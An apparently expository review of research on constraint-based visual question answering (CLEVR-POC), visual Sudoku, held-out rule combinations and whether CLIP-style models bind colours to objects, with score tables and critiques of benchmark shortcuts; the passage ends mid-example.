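An environment consists of up to 15 filled-in templates, with at least two for each region. The dataset spreads its scenes evenly over about 30 environments. A few general rules apply to every environment. For example, a region holds at most three objects, and no two objects match in colour, shape, size and material all at once.

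The templates are in answer-set programming, a logic language in which a person states facts and rules and a solver finds the situations that satisfy all of them. A constraint in this language describes something that must not happen:

:- object(X), at(X, 0), hasProperty(X, size, large).

This line excludes any scene with an object X that is in region 0 and is large. Adding "not" before the last condition would instead exclude any scene with an object in region 0 that is not large, so every object there would have to be large.

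To make a question, the solver first finds complete scenes that obey the constraints. A program picks one of these scenes, removes an object at random and renders the rest. It then fills in a CLEVR question template to ask for the colour, shape, size or material of the missing object. The solver computes the correct answer, which is a set of values:

answer = {v : in at least one complete scene that contains the visible objects and obeys every constraint, the hidden object fits the question's description and has the value v}

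The program discards a question if every value remains possible. An answer about colour is a set containing at least one of the eight colours but not all of them. There are 2⁸ − 2 = 254 possible answers about colour, 14 about shape, six about size and two about material.

### Solving a question by elimination

In one of the dataset's scenes, the hidden object is a small red rubber sphere. The question is what size the other red rubber object with the same shape as the big purple object is. In the picture, the big purple object is a sphere, so the hidden object must be a red rubber sphere. The constraints then determine where it could be.

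| Region | Relevant constraints | Could a red rubber sphere be there? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No large objects, no cylinders, no cones | Yes, if it is small or medium |
| 1 | No rubber objects | No |
| 2 | Only metal objects, no spheres | No |
| 3 | Every object is metal or blue | No |

Only region 0 is left, so the correct answer is "small or medium". The answer "small" would count as wrong, even though the removed object was small, because the constraints also allow a medium one.

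This solution uses only one fact from the picture, the shape of the purple object. In other cases the visible objects matter more. If a medium red rubber sphere were already in view, the hidden object would have to be small, because no two objects may match in all four properties.

### The systems and their scores

Abraham and colleagues tested a classifier based on CLIP, two neuro-symbolic systems and GPT-4 on its own. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each gave exactly the right set of values, with datasets of three sizes.

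| System | What it receives besides the question | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 12,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP classifier | Image | 5.0 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| CLIP classifier | Image, constraints in logic notation | 3.5 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| CLIP classifier | Image, constraints in English | 6.0 | 17.0 | 22.8 |
| NS-VQA with a trained question parser | Correct list of objects, constraints in logic notation | 2.0 | 15.2 | 23.1 |
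| GPT-4 alone | Correct list of objects, constraints in English | 46.3 | not tested | not tested |
| NS-VQA with GPT-4 as question parser | Correct list of objects, constraints in logic notation | 92.5 | 95.5 | 94.4 |

The CLIP classifier uses CLIP's two networks to turn the image and the question into one vector each, and an older language model, GPT-2, to turn the constraints into a third. A small classifier takes the three vectors and predicts yes or no for each of 17 values, such as "red", "cone" and "medium". Only this small classifier was trained. Because the correct label is "no" for most of the 17 values on any given question, training penalised a missed value five times as heavily as a wrongly predicted one.

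A second measure, the Jaccard index, gives partial credit. It divides the number of values that the correct and predicted sets share by the number that occur in either set. For example, "small" scores ½ if the correct answer is "small or medium". With constraints in English and 12,000 examples, the CLIP classifier scored 44.7%. GPT-4 alone scored 51.6%.

Random guessing provides a useful comparison. In the experiments, 40% of the questions were about colour, 40% about shape, 10% about size and 10% about material. A guesser that knew only which property was at issue, and chose among the allowed sets at random, would be exactly right on

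0.4/254 + 0.4/14 + 0.1/6 + 0.1/2 ≈ 9.7%

of the questions. More than half of that comes from material, where there are only two possible answers. The CLIP classifier's best score is therefore about 13 points above guessing, and with 2,000 examples all three versions did worse than a guesser would.

### Neuro-symbolic systems and their question parsers

Abraham and colleagues made the two neuro-symbolic systems by adding a logic solver to NS-VQA, a system from the CLOSURE experiments. The solver combines the question parser's output with the constraints and a list of the visible objects. In principle, an image network produces that list, but the researchers assumed in their experiments that the network made no mistakes.

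The trained parser first learned from pairs of questions and correct programs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it whenever its program led to the correct answer. This second stage reduced the share of correct programs from 50.4% to zero in the run that started from about 2,000 pairs, and from 44.9% to 3.7% in the run that started from about 1,000. The reward depended only on the answer, so it also reinforced wrong programs that happened to lead to the correct answer. The system still answered up to 23.1% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the CLIP classifier, so scores in this range are evidently possible without understanding the question.

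GPT-4 did much better as a parser after seeing 28 examples of questions with their programs. The resulting 94.4% accuracy mainly measures how well it translated questions into programs. The system received a perfect description of the picture, and its solver was the same one that had produced the correct answers, so a correct program always led to a correct answer. The questions also came from only six CLEVR templates, so 28 examples could cover each template several times.

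On its own, GPT-4 received the list of objects as text, the constraints in English and two solved examples. It scored 46.3%, compared with 92.5% for the combined system on the same dataset size. Abraham and colleagues concluded from this gap that language models should translate and leave the reasoning to a solver. But the two set-ups also differ in how they present the constraints, and the English versions are not always equivalent to the logical ones.

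One solved example in GPT-4's prompt illustrates the problem. It asks for the colour of a hidden cylinder, and the correct answer is grey. The decisive constraint requires a pair of grey objects of the same size "in regions 3 and 2 together". Two medium grey spheres are visible in region 3, so a person reading the English would probably consider the constraint satisfied, and the cylinder could then be any of the eight colours. But the logic template requires one of the pair in each region. No grey object is visible in region 2, so the hidden cylinder must be there and be grey. The prompt also gives the total number of objects as six, although it lists six visible objects and a seventh is hidden.

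The example with the red rubber sphere contains a similar mismatch. Its English version forbids any pair of same-coloured objects across regions 0 and 3, while the logic version allows one such pair. GPT-4's score therefore probably understates how well it could apply constraints at the time. The score is even less informative about current models, because GPT-4 and the other models in this study have long been superseded. The research organisation Epoch AI lists several later generations in its capability index, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

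### Why supplying the constraints helped so little

Most CLEVR-POC questions have no definite answer without the constraints. Yet with 12,000 examples, adding the constraints in English raised the CLIP classifier's score by only 8 points, and adding them in logic notation raised it by 3.

Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that such networks need better ways of incorporating symbolic knowledge. The classifier's design may also be part of the reason. It uses a network not trained for the purpose to compress several dozen sentences into a single vector. A detail such as "no large objects in region 0" may be lost in the compression, which would leave the classifier with no constraint to apply. GPT-2's training data presumably also contained far more English than answer-set programming, which would explain why English worked better.

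The classifier may have gained 8 points by using the list of constraints to recognise the environment, rather than by applying the constraints. Scenes from the same environment come with the same list, so its vector can serve as a label for the environment. With 12,000 examples and 30 environments, each label has about 400 examples, from which a classifier could learn that hidden objects in environment 17 are usually small or medium without using what the constraints mean. The gain from English constraints grew from 1 point with 2,000 examples to 5 with 6,000 and 8 with 12,000. One would expect this growth if the classifier were learning which hidden objects are common in each environment, but a classifier slowly learning to apply the constraints could produce the same pattern.

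As a simple control, replacing the list of constraints with an arbitrary number for each environment could help to separate these explanations. A classifier that used the list as a label would score the same, while one that applied the constraints would drop to the score it gets without them, or at least to the score it could reach by learning about each environment from examples.

Abraham and colleagues argue that a learning system cannot easily memorise the constraints, because they vary across the dataset. But they vary among only about 30 environments, and the paper and its appendices report no test on environments kept out of training. The CLEVR-POC scores therefore do not show whether any of the trained networks could handle a new set of constraints.

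### Holding out environments, templates and combinations

The obvious next step is to train on some environments and test on others. We can see what this would reveal in a simplified version of the task, where the hidden object is always in the same region, each environment allows exactly two of the four shapes there, and the question asks which shapes are possible. Five of the six pairs of shapes define the training environments, which are equally common, and the sixth, "sphere or cone", is held out.

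Three kinds of model would behave differently on this task. A model that memorises environments reproduces the answers paired with each list of constraints in training, and for a new list it gives the answers from the most similar training list. A model that uses average frequencies ignores the list and always answers with the cube and the cylinder, the two most common shapes in the training answers. A model that applies constraints eliminates the shapes that the list excludes.

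| Model | Exactly right, training environments | Exactly right, held-out environment | Jaccard index, held-out environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises environments | 100% | 0% | up to 33% |
| Uses average frequencies | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Applies constraints | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A test on the training environments cannot distinguish a model that has memorised answers from one that applies the constraints. It can show that a model relies on average frequencies, but only if the score is exact accuracy. The frequency model has a Jaccard index of 47% on these environments, because its answer usually shares one shape with the correct answer. The CLIP classifier's actual scores, 22.8% and 44.7%, happen to be close to those of this very simple strategy.

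The real CLEVR-POC would give less clear-cut results. An answer such as "small or medium" is correct in many environments, so a model could get some questions right in a new environment from memory or answer frequency alone. Training and testing the same model without the constraints would provide a baseline. It would also help to pair questions that share a picture and wording but have different constraints that lead to different answers. A model that ignores the constraints can get at most one question in each pair right.

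New environments can still consist of familiar constraints. If "no cones in region 0" occurs in several training environments, a model may have learned what to do with that particular sentence. A stricter test holds out whole templates, for instance by excluding every constraint of the form "exactly N" from the training set, whatever the region or property. Memorising and average frequencies would fail here, as they do on a new environment. A model that applied constraints using a separate procedure for each template would also fail, but one that worked from the meaning of the sentence would succeed. This test is strict only for a network trained from scratch, because a VLM trained on web text has already learned what "exactly two" means.

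The last step is to hold out combinations of templates. Suppose region 1 must contain exactly one cone and none is visible there, and all objects in region 1 must be yellow or blue. The question asks for the hidden object's colour. Answering it requires both constraints, because the first places the object in region 1 and the second limits the colour of objects there to yellow or blue. A model that had learned to use each template only separately would fail on this question, even though it had practised both.

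The NS-VQA system with GPT-4 would probably score about as well on all these tests as it does now, because its constraints go straight to the solver in logic notation and no part of the system has to learn them. For the same reason, its success would not be evidence that a neural network had learned to apply constraints.

*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) makes similar distinctions outside CLEVR-POC, using puzzles from small artificial worlds that each have several rules. It separates new puzzles in a known world from new combinations of trained rules, pairs of rules that never occurred together, and rules that never occurred at all. One held-out rule links rows 1 and 6 with an offset of 3. Training puzzles link these rows with offsets of 1 and 2, and other rows with an offset of 3. Every part of the held-out rule therefore appears in training, as with the blue cube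 tested after training on red cubes and blue spheres.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tested language models, without images, on constraint templates held out of training. The constraints applied to the model's own text, such as a maximum number of sentences. Training on a larger and more varied set of templates improved performance on the held-out ones. The paper also varied the numbers within templates, for example by training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. The same test could be applied to the "exactly N" constraints in CLEVR-POC.

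### Recovering constraints from images

In CLEVR-POC, the model receives the constraints. Discovering them from examples is harder, and researchers used visual Sudoku for this in 2026. A small Sudoku is a 4×4 grid in which each of four symbols appears exactly once in every row, column and 2×2 block. In the visual version, the symbols are pictures, such as handwritten digits or items of clothing.

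*Think-Verify-Revise* (Afshari, Basci and colleagues, 2026) combines a VLM, Llama 4 Maverick, with a neuro-symbolic checker. The VLM looks at three example boards and proposes a rule in logic. The checker tests how well this rule separates valid boards from corrupted ones, and the next prompt includes the result and the earlier attempts. The checker uses fuzzy logic, where statements have a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so it can train its own image network while testing a rule, for example by learning which pictures count as the same symbol.

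The VLM found the correct constraint, that no two cells in the same row, column or block may contain the same value, after 19 attempts with digits, 13 with Latin letters and 9 with Japanese characters. The three formulas were written differently but were logically equivalent. With clothing, the VLM had found only part of the constraint when it reached the limit of 20 attempts. The checker could still use the correct rule on clothing when Afshari and colleagues supplied the version found with digits. It then scored a valid board higher than a corrupted one about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Discovering the rule from pictures of clothes was therefore harder than applying it to them.

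The result is weaker evidence of discovery than it first appears. The prompt supplied the five relations that a rule could use: same row, same column, same block, same location and same value. These are exactly those Sudoku needs, and a model trained on web text has read the rules of Sudoku many times. The search also stopped when a rule did well enough on the test boards, so those boards helped to select the rule. Afshari and colleagues had also used a handwritten version of the correct constraint to choose the image network's design, though they did not show that constraint to the VLM. An invented constraint, such as requiring neighbouring cells in a grid to contain the same symbol, would make a better test.

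Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, asked language models to write a different part of the system, the rules a solver uses to answer CLEVR questions. They started with a complete set of 72 rules and deleted all those that mentioned one operation, such as counting or comparing colours. A language model received examples that the solver could no longer answer, proposed replacement rules, and corrected them using the solver's error messages and wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro restored full accuracy for all nine operations in the experiment, while Llama 3 failed completely on four of them. The scenes and questions were already in correct logical form, so the experiment did not test vision. Some of the deleted rules also closely resembled remaining ones, so a model could, for example, write the rule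 for selecting large objects by slightly changing the one for small objects.

*RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a larger dataset that tests held-out combinations of visual rules. Each problem contains six pictures that follow a rule and six that don't, a format known as a Bongard problem. The 62 basic rules cover properties such as number, symmetry and containment. Xu and colleagues held out 24 combinations of familiar rules for testing, for example that outlined shapes outnumber filled ones and that the filled ones are above the others. Some of the six counterexamples satisfy one half of the combination, so neither half alone is enough to separate the groups.

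The models' three tasks were to choose the rule from several options, state it in their own words, and write a program that draws scenes obeying a rule given in words. The table compares GPT-6-Sol, which had no training on the dataset, with UniLIP, a small VLM that Xu and colleagues trained on it. The last two rows show the percentage of scenes that obeyed the rule.

| Task | Model | Familiar rules | Held-out combinations |
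|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule | GPT-6-Sol | 68.8 | 84.1 |
| Choose the rule | UniLIP | 85.0 | 66.0 |
| State the rule | GPT-6-Sol | 21.3 | 5.3 |
| State the rule | UniLIP | 24.6 | 16.5 |
| Draw scenes from the rule | GPT-6-Sol | 85.4 | 83.4 |
| Draw scenes from the rule | UniLIP | 71.0 | 38.4 |

UniLIP had practised the rules in one column, while the other column contains new combinations of them. GPT-6-Sol had practised neither, so its results reflect only how hard the two sets of problems are. It drew correct scenes almost equally often in both columns, which suggests that the combinations are not much harder to put into a program. Most of UniLIP's 33-point drop is therefore probably because the combinations were new to it. This is uncertain because there were only 24 held-out rules to draw and the two models worked from different instructions.

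GPT-6-Sol was good at applying a combination of constraints given in words and at recognising one among several options, but it rarely stated one correctly after looking at the pictures. A small language model graded these statements and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample. However, if few statements were correct, a grader that rejected all of them would also agree with people most of the time, so some of the low scores may still reflect strict grading.

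### Solving full puzzles

Ordinary Sudoku tests whether a model can apply known constraints many times in a row. In *AdaC-GRPO*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs pictures of puzzles in three grid sizes. The percentages are the shares of puzzles a model solved completely on its first attempt.

| Model | 4×4 | 6×6 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.7 | 73.0 | 35.6 |
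| o3 | 98.4 | 90.7 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 91.4 | 65.6 |

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The constraints are essentially the same at every size, so ignorance of them cannot explain the steep drop in o3's score. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to longer chains of deduction rather than errors in reading the picture. Larger grids also have more digits to read, but the results for 9×9 puzzles alone support their explanation. When they sorted these puzzles by how much deduction a standard solver needed, o3's score fell from 20.3% in the easiest quarter to zero in the hardest. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, solved hardly any 6×6 puzzles even when it received them as text.

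A solver can help with such chains of deduction by checking a model's work. In *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*, Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà (2026) let VLMs fill in a 9×9 grid from a picture and try again after mistakes. GPT-5.5 solved 45 of 200 puzzles when told only that its solution contained a conflict, and 73 when a solver found the largest set of its digits that could all be correct together and highlighted the others in red.

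This feedback reminds the model of the constraints and can also show it where its errors are. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so a solver that also knows the printed digits will highlight exactly the cells the model got wrong. Part of the improvement may come from trying other digits in those cells rather than from better reasoning.

The prompts also told the models to output only the answer, which may have hurt GPT-5.5's performance. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested language models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, presented as text. GPT-5.2 improved 81-fold from no reasoning to maximum reasoning effort. In a separate comparison, letting it check its moves against the constraints as it went raised its score from 20.2% to 56.0%.

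## Whether CLIP matches each colour to the right object

A model can apply a constraint such as "no cube in region 0 is red" only if it identifies which object in the picture is red. Researchers call this ability binding, because it ties each property to the right object. A model can detect a cube, a sphere, something red and something blue in a scene without binding the colours to the shapes. Much of the research on binding in VLMs concerns CLIP.

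### What a list of words leaves out

CLIP turns a picture and a caption into separate vectors before comparing them. Both vectors must therefore encode which colour belongs to which object, in a form that the cosine score can compare.

Suppose that each vector were just the sum of one vector for every word or property, for example

red = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1), cube = (1, 1), sphere = (2, 1)

"Red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" would both have the vector (7, 5), because the order of addition makes no difference. The two captions would therefore get the same score with every picture. Researchers call such a model a bag of words, or a bag of concepts.

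A bag of words can still distinguish "red cube" (2, 3) from "red sphere" (3, 3) if the picture shows one object. It would also do well in CLIP's training, because the wrong captions in a batch usually describe quite different pictures.

### The Concept Binding Benchmark

In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested binding with three sets of CLEVR-style images. One set shows single objects, another shows two objects of different colours and shapes, and the third shows two objects in a spatial relation. They held out the same eight colour-shape pairs that CoGenT reserves for condition B. Each image has one correct caption and four wrong ones, so random guessing would score 20%. The table gives percentage accuracy for CLIP as OpenAI released it and for a version fine-tuned on the training combinations.

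| Test | Original CLIP, training combinations | Original CLIP, held-out combinations | Fine-tuned CLIP, training combinations | Fine-tuned CLIP, held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 94.2 | 92.4 | 99.0 | 78.5 |
| Two objects | 27.0 | 31.4 | 86.9 | 0.3 |
| Relations | 26.8 | 0.0 | 49.6 | 0.0 |

The original CLIP did well on pictures of one object, but on pictures of two it did about as well as a bag of concepts, meaning a model that detects which colours and shapes are present but not which belong together. For a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the choices might be "red cube", "red sphere", "yellow cube", "blue sphere" and "red cylinder". Such a model can rule out the last two, because the picture contains nothing blue and no cylinder, but it would have to guess among the first three and would be right one time in three. CLIP scored 31.4% on the held-out pairs,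 although its results varied a lot and it scored only 7.2% on two further pairs reserved for validation.

The score of zero on relations overstates CLIP's failure, because all the held-out pictures showed the same arrangement, a cylinder in front of a cube. CLIP always chose a caption with the right two shapes and the wrong relation. A model that ignored the arrangement could get the same result by always scoring the caption for the reverse arrangement slightly higher. That model would score 100% if all the pictures showed the reverse.

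Fine-tuned CLIP's score of 0.3% on two objects is far below chance, so it needs another explanation. Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, suspect that the wrong captions used in fine-tuning caused it. If a training picture shows a red sphere and a blue cube, one of the swapped captions is "red cube", which is a held-out pair. "Red cube" therefore appears repeatedly during training, but always as a wrong caption, much as in CoGenT's training questions.

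Lewis and colleagues also replaced CLIP's text network with models from linguistics that build a phrase's vector by an explicit rule. One of them, which treats each adjective as a matrix that multiplies the noun's vector, scored 99.4% on the training combinations with two objects and 0.1% on the held-out ones. None of these models did clearly better than guessing on held-out pairs of objects. All of them had to match CLIP's existing image vectors, so a compositional rule on the text side alone was not enough.

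Pearson and colleagues added cones to the benchmark, tested two other kinds of model, and fine-tuned every model on correct captions only. One of the added models, ViLT, is a transformer that processes the picture and the caption together. The other, the Diffusion Classifier, uses the image generator Stable Diffusion. It adds noise to the picture and picks the caption that best helps the generator predict that noise. For pictures of one object, the models chose among all 32 pairs of colour and shape. For pictures of two objects, they chose among five captions, two of which paired one object's colour with the other's shape.

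| Fine-tuned model | One object, seen | One object, unseen | Two objects, seen | Two objects, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.6 | 91.2 | 75.4 | 23.4 |
| ViLT | 94.7 | 77.2 | 99.9 | 83.5 |
| Diffusion Classifier | 97.2 | 99.5 | 51.9 | 73.0 |

CLIP's 23.4% on unseen pairs is well above the earlier 0.3%, which supports the suspicion about wrong captions, but it is still close to guessing. The score depends heavily on the choice of captions, since the same fine-tuned CLIP scored 80.2% when it chose among three unseen captions, none of them swapped.

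ViLT did much better on two objects, perhaps because it doesn't have to compress the picture before processing the caption. But its pretraining also differs from CLIP's, so the design may not be the only reason. The Diffusion Classifier did better on unseen combinations than on seen ones, which suggests that the two sets of pictures differ in difficulty. The original CLIP, which wasn't trained on either set, also scored 13 points higher on the unseen one.

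All three models had trouble with "left" and "right" when the choices included swapped captions. On unseen arrangements, CLIP scored 34.8% and the Diffusion Classifier 38.3%, while ViLT stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing.

### Binding within each network

CLIP could fail at matching because its vectors lack information about which colour belongs to which object, or because its image and text vectors encode that information differently. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) distinguished between these possibilities using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from CLIP's output vector, such as the colour of the cube.

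On CLEVR scenes with two objects and eight possible colours, the probes found the right colour in 96% of image vectors and 100% of text vectors. But CLIP itself picked the correct caption over the swapped one only 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

The high probe scores overstate how much binding CLIP has learned. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained networks to recognise every colour in a scene without linking it to an object, and probes on those networks still scored 66% on images and 85% on text. Their visual search experiment gives better evidence of binding. Each picture contains many green spheres and red cubes, and half also contain one red sphere. A representation that only recorded which colours and shapes were present would hardly change when the red sphere was added, because the picture already contains red things and spheres. A classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors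 detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time, even among 35 objects, whereas one trained on an untrained network's vectors did no better than guessing.

Koishigarina and colleagues then tried to recover the binding by multiplying each text vector by a matrix A before the comparison:

score(x, t) = f(x) · A g(t)

They trained only A, using correct and swapped captions, and left both of CLIP's networks unchanged. Accuracy on the CLEVR captions rose from 58% to 95%. Both vectors therefore already contained the information about which colour belonged to which object, but in forms that did not match.

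The result is weaker evidence about new combinations. Koishigarina and colleagues note that they tested binding but not generalisation, whereas Lewis and colleagues tested both. The probes have a similar limit, because a probe for the colour of cubes can't learn to predict "red" unless it is trained on red cubes.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) examined unseen objects. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to the sum of one vector for each object. When they subtracted one object's vector from the scene's and added another's, the result was nearly the same as CLIP's vector for a scene with that object replaced. Each object's vector is itself largely a sum of vectors for its properties, a pattern known as linear factorisation. Swapping properties between objects doesn't change the total of these property vectors, so the information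 about which property belongs to which object must be in the rest of the objects' vectors.

Uselis and colleagues tested whether the remainder follows a rule by training small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its objects. They then tested the networks on scenes made up entirely of held-out objects. Once training covered more than 30% of the possible objects, the predicted vectors contained the right properties in over 80% of cases. The predicted image vectors, however, never contained the right objects in more than 20% of cases. CLIP seems to have something closer to a separate entry for each combination than a general way of joining a colour to a shape. If so, nothing would make its image and text networks produce matching vectors for a combination that neither has seen. Other kinds of predictor gave similar results, but they could all have missed a more complicated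 rule.

Comparing two vectors doesn't by itself cause the limitation. Uselis and colleagues trained models from scratch with CLIP's two-network design, mostly on scenes written as lists of symbols, and some of the models matched unseen objects almost perfectly. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to train on about half of them to do this. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training increased from 30% to 40%.

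The successful models appeared to multiply the vectors for properties as well as adding them. Multiplying the example vectors from above entry by entry, and then adding the two objects, gives

red × cube + blue × sphere = (1, 2) + (6, 1) = (7, 3)

blue × cube + red × sphere = (3, 1) + (2, 2) = (5, 3)

The two captions now point in different directions, so the cosine can tell them apart.

Another remedy is to change how CLIP compares its vectors. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* reports that matching parts of the caption to regions of the picture greatly improved results without changing CLIP's networks. This fits the evidence that CLIP's vectors contain much of the needed information but a single overall comparison fails to use it.

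### Fine-tuning on swapped captions

The most common remedy is to fine-tune CLIP with altered captions as wrong answers. NegCLIP, a well-known example, was trained on photographs and captions from COCO, a large public collection. Researchers usually measure such improvements on ARO and SugarCrepe, two benchmarks that test whether a model scores the correct caption above altered ones. Koishigarina and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent.

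| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, properties | 63 | 71 |
| ARO, relations | 63 | 81 |
| ARO, word order in COCO captions | 48 | 86 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 62 | 75 |

Researchers continue to report gains from new methods. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports an improvement over ordinary fine-tuning of 26.9% on word order but only 2.3% on properties, the part of ARO closest to matching colours to objects.

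Some of these tests can be solved without the picture. ARO pairs "the crouched cat and the open door" with "the open cat and the crouched door", and anyone can guess which caption describes a real photograph. Lewis and colleagues mention this weakness as a possible reason for the improvements on ARO. CLIP gets only 63% on ARO's test of properties, where guessing gets 50%, so a program that picks the more plausible sentence could match it even if it made many mistakes. SugarCrepe uses a language model to write more natural wrong captions, but Pearson and colleagues point out that the correct captions are still more likely to resemble text from the training data.

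Fine-tuning can also teach a model to detect altered captions. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested for this by adding a third caption, altered without changing its meaning. For the cat and the door, it is "the open door and the crouched cat", which changes only the word order. A model passes only if both correct captions score higher than the wrong one. Random guessing gets 50% on the usual two-caption test and 33.3% on the new one.

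| Model | Swapped words, usual test | Swapped words, with third caption | Replaced words, usual test | Replaced words, with third caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.5 | 49.6 | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| NegCLIP | 70.9 | 56.7 | 68.6 | 52.1 |
| DAC-LLM | 72.0 | 61.1 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful and harmless changes | 73.2 | 61.1 | 69.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 |

DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions from a language model, with some words replaced to make them wrong. On replaced words, it beat CLIP by 26 points on the usual test but by 2 points when the third caption was added. On average, it scored the harmless rewordings slightly lower than the wrong captions. Kamath and colleagues explain that every small alteration in its training had made a caption wrong, so the model could succeed by lowering the score of any caption that looked altered.

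The gains on swapped words shrank less. NegCLIP's lead over CLIP fell from about 10 points to 7, so fine-tuning had taught it more than how to spot altered captions. Training on both kinds of change gave the best result on replaced words, but did not teach the model to recognise in general which changes matter. Versions trained on only one kind of change did much worse on the other kind than the version trained on both.

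### Colours and objects already paired in COCO

A model might also pass a binding test by remembering which colours and objects it has seen together. Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested this in two ways in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (ICML 2026). They first used synthetic images in which the pairs of property and object were all seen in training, partly unseen or all unseen. Accuracy fell at each step for all nine versions of CLIP they tried.

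They then examined ARO's test of properties, using COCO to estimate which pairs the fine-tuned models had already seen. The correct captions overlapped with pairs in COCO in 79.8% of cases, and the swapped captions in 41.8%. Suppose a model ignored the picture, chose the caption that overlapped with COCO, and guessed if both or neither did. If those figures are shares of captions, its accuracy would be

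½ + ½ × (0.798 − 0.418) = 69%

This score is above CLIP's 63% and just below NegCLIP's 71%. It doesn't prove that NegCLIP works this way, but 71% on this test is only weak evidence that a model matches each colour to the right object.

To remove the advantage, Peng and colleagues kept only the examples in which either all or none of the pairs occurred in COCO, and the ranking of the models changed. Only about 345 of the 28,748 test examples (1.2%) had no pair from COCO. With so few, chance alone can easily shift a score by two or three points, so part of the reordering in that group may be noise. Scores also dropped from seen to unseen pairs on two other benchmarks, BiVLC and VisMin, though less clearly.

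The overlap matters because many methods train on COCO. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) compares models on 16 benchmarks and finds that the best were all fine-tuned on COCO. They averaged 56% to 58%, compared with 52% for CLIP. Several of the benchmarks, including ARO and SugarCrepe, take their images from COCO or Visual Genome, a related collection.

Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix scored 68% on ARO's properties when trained on web captions and 69% when trained on COCO, so similarity to COCO may not fully explain its score. But brown dogs and white frisbees are also common in web captions, so the matrix may still have benefited from familiar pairs. CLIP may also have learned such pairs from its own, much larger training data.

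### Auto-Comp and CompoSET

Two benchmarks from 2026 remove some of these shortcuts by generating new pictures. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) combines everyday objects with 20 colours, uses an image generator to draw them, and discards pictures that fail automatic checks. A language model given only the captions chose correctly between two of them 51.2% of the time, so the plausibility of a caption barely helped.

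In the swap test, the wrong captions assign the same colours to the same objects in every other possible way. The confusion test also allows repeats, such as "a red cube and a red sphere". The table gives percentage accuracy for objects on a white background. SigLIP is a family of models similar to CLIP but trained with a different objective.

| Model | Two objects, swap | Two objects, confusion | Three objects, swap | Three objects, confusion |
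|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 6.3 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 55.2 | 34.3 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| NegCLIP | 59.5 | 35.1 | 18.2 | 5.5 |
| Best CLIP or SigLIP score | 74.0 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generating model | 89.9 | 66.0 | 89.8 | 31.6 |

The best of the matching models had some success with two objects but hardly beat guessing with three. Sbrolli and colleagues infer that the models learned a heuristic for pairs rather than a general way of binding. NegCLIP's improvement was also much smaller than on ARO. The generating model handled swaps among three objects but often failed when the captions could repeat a colour or an object. That test has 729 possible captions, so a lower score is expected, but people scored 96% on a version with 50 possible captions.

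The checks on the pictures also introduce a bias. Only about a quarter of the planned two-object scenes on white backgrounds passed, so combinations that the image generator draws badly are underrepresented. Gemma 3, a VLM that generates text, had named every colour correctly in the remaining pictures, but it still chose the wrong caption in about 12% of the two-object swap tests. Naming each colour correctly when asked directly therefore did not guarantee choosing the right caption.

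Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, changed the picture as well as the caption. They started with 80 realistic scenes and made about 22 edited versions of each, for example by turning a red tin blue. An edit changed 8% of the pixels on average, whereas the paired pictures in many earlier benchmarks differed in about 97%. The model scores each of two pictures against each of two captions, and passes only if both correct matches score higher than both wrong ones. Four of the 24 possible rankings of the four scores meet this condition, so random scores would pass 16.7% of the time.

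None of the 22 matching models reached that level. The best, a version of SigLIP-2, scored 13.9%, although it had scored 49.5% on BiVLC, which has the same pass rule but less similar pictures. Delisle and Perona conclude that much of the recent progress probably came from how earlier benchmarks were built.

A score below 16.7% doesn't necessarily mean that a model matches the colours wrongly. Consider these invented scores:

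| Picture | "A red tin" | "A blue tin" |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a red tin | 0.300 | 0.280 |
| Edited, with a blue tin | 0.290 | 0.285 |

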